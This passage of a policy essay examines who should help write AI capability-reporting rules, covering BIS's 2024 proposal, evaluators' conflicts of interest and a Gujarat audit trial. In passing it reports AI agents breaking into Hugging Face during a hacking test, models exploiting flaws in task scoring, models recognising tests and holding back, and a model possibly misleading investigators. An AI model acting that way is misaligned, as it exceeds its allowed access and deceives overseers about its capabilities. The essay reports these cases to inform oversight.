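The associations made a good practical point about secrecy. BIS wanted the notices by email and had not described how it would protect the answers. SIIA warned that sending an encrypted file in one email and its password in another is little help once an intruder can read the mailbox. But protecting reports from thieves is different from keeping them from other experts, and the two are easy to confuse. IAPS suggested that BIS set criteria for passing safety-critical information to specific bodies, and perhaps act as a clearing house.

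The two sides disagreed most clearly about how much detail companies should report. SIIA wanted a short survey, partly because BIS might receive more data than it could handle, with open-ended answers to some questions so that companies could explain themselves. Some explanation is useful, but free-text answers are hard to compare and leave room for vague claims such as "does not meaningfully help". Chaudhry asked for the raw data from red-team tests, including odd results that testers had discarded, because an average can hide the one answer that would help an attacker. He also wanted anonymous profiles of the testers, with their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. Companies could provide the profiles easily. Raw data would be useful only to an agency with staff who could analyse it, so SIIA's worry about too much data was reasonable.

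All of these reports would still come from the company. Its researchers may disagree about what a test means, but the official answer will normally give only one view. IAPS therefore proposed a voluntary way for individual employees and third parties to report directly to BIS. Chaudhry made a similar proposal for employees, and noted that it would help with honest disagreements as well as deception. The trade associations didn't ask for anything similar. Some direct reports would be mistaken, and BIS would need people who could identify the errors. But direct reporting is the only proposal in the six comments that would let officials check a company's account against the views of people who had worked on the tests.

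CCIA and IAPS agreed that BIS should not write the questions alone. CCIA wanted an open consultation on the questionnaire, but also wanted BIS to refine the process "in close consultation with industry", especially with the companies likely to exceed the thresholds, of which there were at most 15. IAPS wanted evaluators, civil-society groups and other public bodies to help develop the reporting standards. If BIS had finalised its draft unchanged, it could have written the questionnaire after consulting only the companies that had to fill it in.

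### Companies with different stakes

The proposal would have affected companies in different ways, although the trade associations wrote as if industry had one interest. A large developer that keeps its weights secret already has security and testing teams, so it could answer most of the questions from existing records. Its main worries would be leaks and how officials might use its test results.

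Developers that publish their weights would have had trouble with the form itself. The Center for Data Innovation objected that the questions about "ownership and possession" of weights don't suit open-source projects, which may have many informal contributors and no clear owner. This objection is weak for the models in question, because a run of 10^26 operations needs an enormous cluster that somebody owns or rents. It is stronger after release, when anyone may hold a copy and there is nothing left to protect. A sensible questionnaire would let the developer say that it had published the weights, then ask what it had tested beforehand.

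The Center also wanted thresholds based on performance, because a model trained with less computing power may be more dangerous than a larger one. Such thresholds would require testing models first, and they would shift the reporting burden between companies. The rules could cover a small, efficient developer and exempt a large one whose model performed poorly.

Small firms otherwise had little at stake in the 2024 text, although SIIA raised concerns about the burden on start-ups. BIS described every company over the thresholds as a well-resourced technology company, and a start-up that only used someone else's model would have had nothing to report. However, BIS expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as the technology advanced, and it planned to update the thresholds. A growing firm would gain more from a say in those updates than from a longer gap between reports.

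The reporting requirements were an especially poor fit for cluster owners that don't train models. The executive order required them to report where their clusters were and how much computing power they had. But every BIS questionnaire had to cover four topics about models: training, weights, red-team results and other safety information. A company that only rents out machines cannot answer most of those questions. BIS could have added suitable ones, since the list was a minimum, but it seems to have drafted the list with developers in mind. CCIA and the Chamber also asked whether an owner had to keep reporting a cluster that hadn't changed.

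Such owners could still provide a useful check. If a customer uses enough computing power for a 10^26 run without sending notice, the owner's records may reveal it. Chaudhry proposed a chip registry and identity checks on large domestic customers for this purpose. But owners have an incentive not to report, because customers would rather rent from a company that does not report on them. Several of the largest owners, such as Google, also train models, so an agency that wants to hear from a company that only rents out computing power would have to consult a smaller one.

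### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect the reports but not the Defense Production Act. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still listed the proposal among rules at the final stage in September 2025. The listing is weak evidence that anyone was working on the proposal, since rules can stay on such lists for a long time. BIS does not appear to have issued a final version.

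National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes an export rule that BIS issued in November 2026 on data centres that give companies based in China and certain other countries access to American chips. Exporters are expected to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 chips, less than a hundredth of the 2024 cluster threshold. At the 2024 rate of 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% use, 750 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, so the rule serves to deny access to chips rather than to spot frontier models. Unlike in 2024, BIS did not invite comments first. The new rule was due to take effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards.

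Federal policy moved towards voluntary government access to developers' models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a June 2026 executive order that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing. Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill would instead require developers to give the National Security Agency information about training and safety tests before release. Reporting before each release avoids the gaps between annual reports, but officials would learn nothing about models that a developer keeps for its own use.

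The questionnaire could still return. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three further bills in Congress that would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI. The regulator's staff would face the questions that BIS left open in 2024, and the same associations would probably send letters again.

### What developers have written themselves

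Developers can influence a standard without waiting for a consultation by publishing guidance that others can borrow from. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside assessments by purpose. In "confirmation", the assessor checks the developer's own tests by repeating them, reviewing their design or following the reasoning from results to conclusions. In "robustness", the assessor applies its own methods or tries to break the model's safeguards. In "supplementation", outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in biosecurity. OpenAI divides its outside testing along similar lines, into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods and probing by subject experts.

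Some of the Forum's advice is specific enough for a drafter to use almost unchanged. It says assessors who can't repeat every test should concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. Reviewers should check whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology, and whether developers are treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum admits that results are difficult to compare without technical standards for capability evaluations.

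However, the developer still makes most of the decisions, including whether and when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they may look. The Forum recommends "appropriate access" for assessors but only "the minimum information necessary", and the developer would usually judge both. The Forum also allows sufficiently independent staff of the developer to carry out one of the assessments it lists under robustness, which stretches the meaning of "third-party". It says it is describing its members' practices rather than setting standards. The danger is that a legislature could later copy these practices into law, as California did with safety frameworks, and include the developer's discretion.

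OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is more specific about what a report should contain. The company distinguishes three claims that a test might support: that a model can do something when testers try hard to bring it out, that one model outperforms another under equal conditions, or that safeguards withstand an attack. A report should state which of these claims the testers examined and describe the tasks, the model and its safeguards, the "harness" (the software and tools through which the model acts), the time and number of attempts allowed, and the checks for misleading results.

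Two of OpenAI's examples show why such details matter. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a test of cyberattack skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A score at the lower budget would have been accurate but misleading. In the other example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours.

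Much of this advice goes against what one might expect OpenAI to want, since testing a model harder will usually make it look more dangerous. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, because many customers will use them that way. This makes sense for OpenAI's models, but the company also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a common harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. A rival could reasonably object that OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it. A shared standard can require testers to name and justify their harness without prescribing a particular one.

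OpenAI can also leave out information in other ways. The details in its list are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and OpenAI does not specify who decides whether a concern justifies withholding something. STREAM, the voluntary standard for chemical and biological tests, at least lets an independent third party see what the developer withholds. OpenAI also wrote the list for reports by outside evaluators and did not promise to describe its own internal tests in the same way. Because the playbook is mainly about AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, it has no item for comparison groups in trials with people. In the invented virology case, a developer could follow the whole list and still not report whether the other 20 students had a search engine or only textbooks.

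## Third-party evaluators and academic groups

The main reason to involve third-party evaluators in drafting a reporting rule is that they have seen tests go wrong in ways that officials and lawyers would not think to ask about. Anyone who has run an uplift trial, for example, would ask what the other 20 students had to work with. But evaluators need developers' permission for much of their work, and many of them would gain from a rule that requires more outside evaluation.

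### What evaluators know about tests

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that a test result may hold only in the setting that produced it. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, adds that results vary more as testers move from a bare model to a complete system and then to several agents working together. The rules can require developers to report the setting and which of these three they tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. A model that holds back on questions about pathogens gets a low score that makes it seem safer than it is, so a report should describe how the testers checked for this.

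Evaluators know how little time they usually get to test a model. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of 2026, before release. SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, an evaluators' standard, states that 20 business days or more are often needed. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice is common. A reporting rule could ask for both the days agreed and the days given, but a drafter who has never waited for access to a model probably wouldn't think to ask for the days given.

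In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data. If a rule required reports to state whether outsiders tested the model, but not whether they got the records they wanted, reports could leave out this kind of problem.

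Evaluators can also compare companies. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments. A developer's own staff normally see only their employer's unpublished results. An evaluator who has worked with several companies can tell officials whether a proposed reporting item is already routine at most of them or would be new to all. Developers may soon weaken this advantage. Reuters reported that one measure they have discussed to protect trade secrets would bar evaluators who work inside one company from working inside another at the same time.

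Lastly, evaluators have no product to launch, so they lose no sales if a model turns out to be dangerous, though they may have something else to lose. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024).

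### The next invitation

At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers would keep working with them, according to the news outlet CalMatters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who backed the state's two 2026 laws on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her much the same. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asks what they avoid saying so that developers will let them back in.

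Neither comment shows that anyone changed a finding. The Hugging Face investigation gives firmer evidence that concern about future access can affect how a report is written. METR and Redwood said they edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it, and that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

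The investigators also depended on OpenAI for computing. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 in credits for this, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), which cites TIME magazine. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the three investigators, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

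The investigation could hardly have happened without the credits. Three people with six days on site would otherwise each have had to read about 3,900 messages a day. The credits are hard to see as a bribe, since they paid nobody's salary and METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments. But an evaluator that depends on a developer's help can investigate only as far as that help allows, and has a reason to stay on good terms for the next time. METR acknowledged this incentive in a disclosure that NPR quotes, writing that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

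Evaluators can also have personal ties to AI developers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI developers, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with developers' staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, thinks some such ties are unavoidable, because people with the right expertise will have met during their careers.

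These pressures push an evaluator to go easy on a developer when it writes up a test. When it helps to write a rule, its interest in future business pushes it to favor stricter testing requirements. It gets more work from a rule that requires outside tests, more days for each test and several evaluators per model than from one that lets developers test themselves. A convener should therefore expect good advice from evaluators on what makes a test misleading, but remember that they would be paid to run the outside tests they recommend. Both pressures can also act at once. An evaluator might ask for mandatory outside testing, which would bring it business, and stay quiet about a duty to publish every disagreement with the developer, which would strain their relationship.

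### Non-profits, firms and universities

The best-known evaluators are mostly non-profits. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. That contract makes METR somewhat more independent of developers, but it also means the office is METR's client when METR comments on European reporting rules.

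Philanthropists pay for much of the rest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, share the same charitable funders, many of which are connected with effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good). He also finds the same people on several boards. Page Hedley, for example, who runs the standards group Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme of a philanthropic organisation. These ties do not give developers control over the non-profits, but shared funders may favour the same few risks, so a convener who includes three of these groups may get only one point of view.

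Commercial auditors have more staff and plenty of experience with clients who dislike their findings, but they also want those clients' other business. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company. Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. A consulting firm might earn far more from selling a developer's products than from assessing them. When writing rules, such a firm is likely to prefer procedures that large teams can repeat for many clients, such as checklists and document reviews. These help verify that a report is complete but are poor at finding an ability that nobody thought to look for.

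Academic groups depend least on developers' permission, because many of them test public products. This frees them to criticise, but they cannot test a model without its safeguards or before its release. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers signed a letter complaining that companies' rules against misuse also deterred honest testing of public products, since researchers might lose their accounts or face legal action. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* names Percy Liang of Stanford among the signatories.

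Universities reward publication, and journals prefer a new method or a surprising result to a repeat of somebody else's test. Hardly anyone builds a career on checking whether developers' appendices name the right model version. Peer review can also take longer than a model stays on the market. When academics help draft a rule, these habits may lead them to favour elaborate new methods over a dull list of required items. They also stand to gain from any clause that makes developers publish data, which would give them material for papers. (That interest happens to coincide with the public's more often than a developer's interest in secrecy does.)

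Companies also fund academic work through grants, free computing, part-time posts and jobs for graduates. A professor who has never worked for a developer may still run a laboratory on one developer's computing credits. Academic publishing has a settled way to handle this, which is to have authors declare their interests. *PNAS*, for example, asks for interests from the 48 months before submission, which would include a recent consultancy or grant. A convener could ask every participant the same question, whatever kind of organisation they come from.

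### The pledges and the letter of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, a voluntary White House accord with the largest developers included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

The evaluators wanted to set the terms. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared as an open letter, and by October it had more than 200 signatures. It calls on all frontier developers to embed evaluators, under at least five conditions:

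- Developers should rely on evaluators that they don't own or govern, that have no other significant commercial business with them and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
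- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Developers may redact text only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' data.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Legal protection and secure funding should back this up.
- Evaluators should have the same access as a senior employee who does comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

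The letter's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the most senior academics in AI, along with the heads of several testing organisations, three people from Transluce, and staff from METR and SecureBio. All signed in a personal capacity. The academics have less to gain commercially, which gives the letter more weight than one from a trade association.

Still, the second condition would multiply demand for services that many of the signatories sell or provide, and the first would exclude a firm like Accenture, which could be their largest competitor. Both conditions are sensible despite that interest. A convener can check this by asking whether each condition would still be worth having if someone else did the work, and both would be. The letter also says that embedded evaluation should add to wider access for independent researchers and not replace it, a position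 that doesn't help its authors.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information and did not ask to approve whole reports.

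OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Assessor | Reported terms |
|---|---|
| METR | "Agreed access", on a narrower scope than METR's own proposal |
| Apollo Research | Four months inside OpenAI, which may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty and chooses the staff to interview |
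| Transluce | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further detail |

The terms for Apollo and Transluce give them less access than a senior employee has, and those for METR and Goodfire are too vague to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to invite them voluntarily, but concludes that Altman has not kept his promise.

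The condition about private conversations may matter most in practice, because staff can point outsiders to the test that went badly. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a rule that lets evaluators interview staff is less useful if those staff fear for their jobs.

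### Two texts that evaluators have written

AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio cited when it disclosed that it had four days for its test, comes from the same forum as the letter. In about 19 pages, it sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and provides a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish, with questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it. A reporting rule could adopt the questions about test conditions almost as written. SecureBio's disclosure shows why they are useful, since readers learned from its answers that the test had been rushed.

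The questions on conflicts of interest are weaker. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist asks whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. His link leads to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have volunteered information about the job talks that the checklist didn't require.

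He finds a second gap in the rule on control. An evaluator qualifies if the developer under test does not control it, even if a rival developer does. The conflict rules of two American heart associations treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not exclude Goodfire because of it.

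Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured". His evidence shows connections and lax questions, but he doesn't identify a finding that anyone softened. The gaps are still real, and they are easy to close. A drafter who borrows from AEF-1 should also cover the several years before the test, pending job offers, and ties to competitors.

The other text is *Frontier AI Auditing*, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose executive director, Miles Brundage, also signed the September letter. It defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. AVERI considers publication alone insufficient because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and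 require expertise to interpret.

AVERI proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how rigorous an audit was. The levels range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even against attempts at deception. A developer that writes "an independent auditor reviewed our tests" may mean four days with a finished product or a year with access to its servers. If a reporting rule required developers to state the level, readers could tell these cases apart. The EU code is similarly vague. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without spelling out what that is in practice.

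However, a level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, and a model with an AAL-3 audit may be more dangerous than one with no audit. The scale also makes more auditing look like progress by definition, which benefits auditors. Before requiring a particular level, a legislature should ask what that level would have uncovered in past cases that the level below would have missed. The Hugging Face incident would be a good first case, because a visit planned for two days turned out to need six.

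### How far the comparison with credit ratings goes

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears that AI audits will repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the banks that put together mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and could choose whichever agency gave the best rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities given the top rating by Moody's, one of the agencies, in 2006 were later downgraded.

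As with credit ratings, the central problem is that a developer chooses who assesses it. But AI evaluators have less leverage than the rating agencies did. Three agencies dominated the ratings market, and a bank that wanted to sell its bonds needed at least one of them. In AI, a few developers face dozens of small evaluators, and no developer needs any particular one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

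The comparison is also premature in another respect. Ratings were valuable to banks because regulators had written them into their rules and many investors could buy only highly rated bonds. An AI evaluation does not yet decide whether a developer may sell its model, so developers have less reason to shop around for a favourable one. That will change if laws require an auditor's approval before release. The best time to decide how auditors are chosen is before that happens, because evaluators and developers will both have more to lose afterwards.

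Besides the conflict of interest, the agencies' models badly underestimated how many homeowners would default at the same time, and an honest analyst with the same model would have made the same error. AI evaluation has a similar weakness, as evaluators readily admit. Paying SecureBio independently would not have shown what it would have found in the other 16 days. A default exposes a bad bond rating within a few years, but a false assurance about biological weapons might go unnoticed until somebody acts on it.

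### What happened in Gujarat

Better evidence on the choice of auditor comes from Indian factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports the results of a two-year experiment in Gujarat. The state already required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and could hire a different one the next year.

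The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of money from the plant.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
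- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The researchers also took independent measurements at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it came from the system rather than from better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most.

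The trial supports the view that the terms under which AI evaluators work matter more than their character. A principled, reputable evaluator may still shade a report if the company it is testing decides whether to hire it again. The trial also shows that better auditing can change how audited companies behave, at least where a regulator can punish them. Many advocates of independent AI testing assume this effect without evidence.

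The trial doesn't show which of the changes caused the improvement, because the 233 plants got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together. A government that adopted only central payment could not count on an 80% improvement, and might get almost none if the threat of re-checks was what kept auditors honest.

Re-checks are also harder for AI. An engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument and expect a similar reading, but two competent teams can get different scores from the same model because they used different prompts or allowed different numbers of attempts. A gap between their results therefore doesn't show that either was dishonest. Repeat tests could expose dishonesty only if a reporting standard required teams to record such choices. This is one of the best arguments for settling the standard before building an audit regime on it.

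Re-checks deter evaluators less when each does only a few assessments a year. If inspectors re-check one audit in five, an auditor that covers 10 factories a year has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one re-check, but an evaluator that assesses three models a year has only a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). With so few frontier models, a government would have to repeat most assessments to get the same deterrent. Random assignment has a similar problem, because only a handful of organisations may be able to test for a given biological capability, and one or two of them may have ties to the developer.

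The Gujarat auditors also worked with pollution limits that the state had already set, and nobody asked them to help write those limits. The trial is therefore a good guide to hiring people to check capability reports, but it doesn't show whether those people should draft the rules for what the reports include.

### Remedies and their costs

Pooled payment is the mildest of the proposals. Developers would pay into a fund, and an independent manager would pay the evaluators. Siegel-Singh supports this, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests using the original structure of the developers' AI Safety Fund, which was run by an outside body, the Meridian Institute. That may also ease the competition-law problems of rivals pooling their money. But METR takes no fees, so replacing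 fees would not make it less dependent on developers. To help METR, the fund would have to buy computing, and developers would still have to give it access to their models. Under the plan, the fund would also decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods to approve, with advice from industry, academia and non-profits. A list of approved methods is a large part of a reporting standard, so a government that lets the fund write the list has delegated much of the drafting.

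In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Siegel-Singh go further. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to audits. This comes closest to the Gujarat system, though a panel of experts that advises California's governor has also suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them. The weakness of the federal fee scheme is that it would be voluntary, so a developer that feared a bad result could stay out unless customers or insurers made membership worthwhile. A single accrediting body would also be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to influence the whole field. Garcia and Siegel-Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and they want Congress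 to preserve a role for those agencies in supervising private auditors.

The history of credit ratings suggests that assigning evaluators will meet resistance. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would have assigned agencies to rate certain complex bonds. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission did so but did not create the board.

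A developer could also give several evaluators equal access, as the September letter asks. Then no evaluator could win favour by leaving something out, because another might report it. This works only if the evaluators make different mistakes, and organisations with the same funders, former colleagues and methods may well make the same ones. It also takes up the time of scarce specialists and gives more people a chance to leak trade secrets. Those drawbacks are easier to justify for a test with grave consequences, such as one on pathogens, than for every item in a report. OpenAI's four agreements bring in several evaluators on unequal terms, so if two of them disagree, readers won't know whether one had less access.

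Giving evaluators editorial control takes few resources and directly addresses the pressure that METR and Redwood described. Developers can fairly object that the details that matter for judging a model's risk can also be valuable trade secrets, and that evaluators are poor judges of what a competitor could use. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which gives the company a veto if it also decides what counts as confidential. A reporting rule can limit the damage by requiring evaluators to state that information is missing, what kind it is, and whether it would change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI already lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions, which covers the first of these disclosures.

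Kokotajlo proposes to address the imbalance of power with a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be, so that evaluators would not have to wait for an invitation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. His organisation also warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Both objections are strongest when the law requires only that an assessment take place. If the law also required evaluators to report publicly how many days they had and what access and records they received, people could see when a company had done the minimum.

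None of this helps university groups without inside access to a company. The 2024 letter called for a "safe harbor", a promise that companies won't ban or sue people who test their products responsibly. Many speakers at that year's workshop agreed. Some valuable research looks like an attack. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described at the workshop how researchers had made a model reveal personal information from its training data. A company can't always tell such a researcher from a thief during the test, and a thief could claim the same protection. The protection would therefore need conditions, such as requiring researchers to report findings to the company promptly and privately, and limiting what they may keep.

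In a report on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration wrote that independent evaluation may depend on exposing some people to liability, perhaps auditors, and protecting others from it, perhaps researchers. This seems right, because other people rely on an auditor's signature and should be able to sue if the audit was careless, while a researcher who finds a flaw the company missed has usually promised nothing to anybody. Protection from lawsuits still wouldn't give researchers the version of the model without safeguards, so academics who help write a rule will often have to judge tests they can't repeat.

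## CBRN experts and information that cannot be published

Academics who can't repeat a test of a model's biological abilities can still check its statistics. To judge whether the result matters, they also need to know which step of making a weapon stops most people, who would realistically try, and what a test score implies about harm. CBRN experts know more about this than AI specialists do. They can also judge which details are an information hazard, meaning true information that would help someone cause harm if published.

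### What the experts know and how reliable it is

Help from a model adds little danger at an easy step but could add a lot at the step where most attempts fail. Much of the difficulty in biology comes from hands-on skills that textbooks teach badly, and people who have worked in a laboratory have seen where beginners go wrong.

Experts' predictions can still be far off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped 153 novices with laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 40.4% would with AI added. A separate survey of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The researchers had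 also expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. A reporting rule should therefore ask developers to record expected success rates before a trial, so that readers can see how well the experts understood the task.

Identifying the attacker takes a different kind of expert. A virologist knows the lab work but not necessarily who would attempt it, and intelligence analysts or terrorism researchers may know more about that. The choice of attacker affects the whole test. The STREAM standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, by McCaslin and colleagues, includes a sample answer for developers that describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A test designed around that group might not show what a trained microbiologist could do with the same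 model.

Careful readers have gone wrong on the third question, what a score implies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier study in which 57 novices working on computers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. Hong and colleagues' best estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42 times, and their data are also compatible with no help at all. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But laboratory biologists would expect such a gap, because knowing the answer is only part of doing the work.

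### A small pool of interested experts

Few organisations write these tests. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a report on a new model that included results from chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) lists five outside organisations (SecureBio, FutureHouse, Gryphon Scientific, Deloitte and Faculty) that between them wrote or helped to write all but one of the tests. All three developers used a version of SecureBio's virology test. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic later chose as an embedded evaluator, helped Anthropic write a set of computational biology tasks.

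Some of the same people also work on several of these projects. Luca Righetti, for example, co-authored STREAM, the paper that applied it to the three reports, and the Hong trial. That experience would be useful to a drafter, but a convener who invited all three teams would not be getting three fully independent views.

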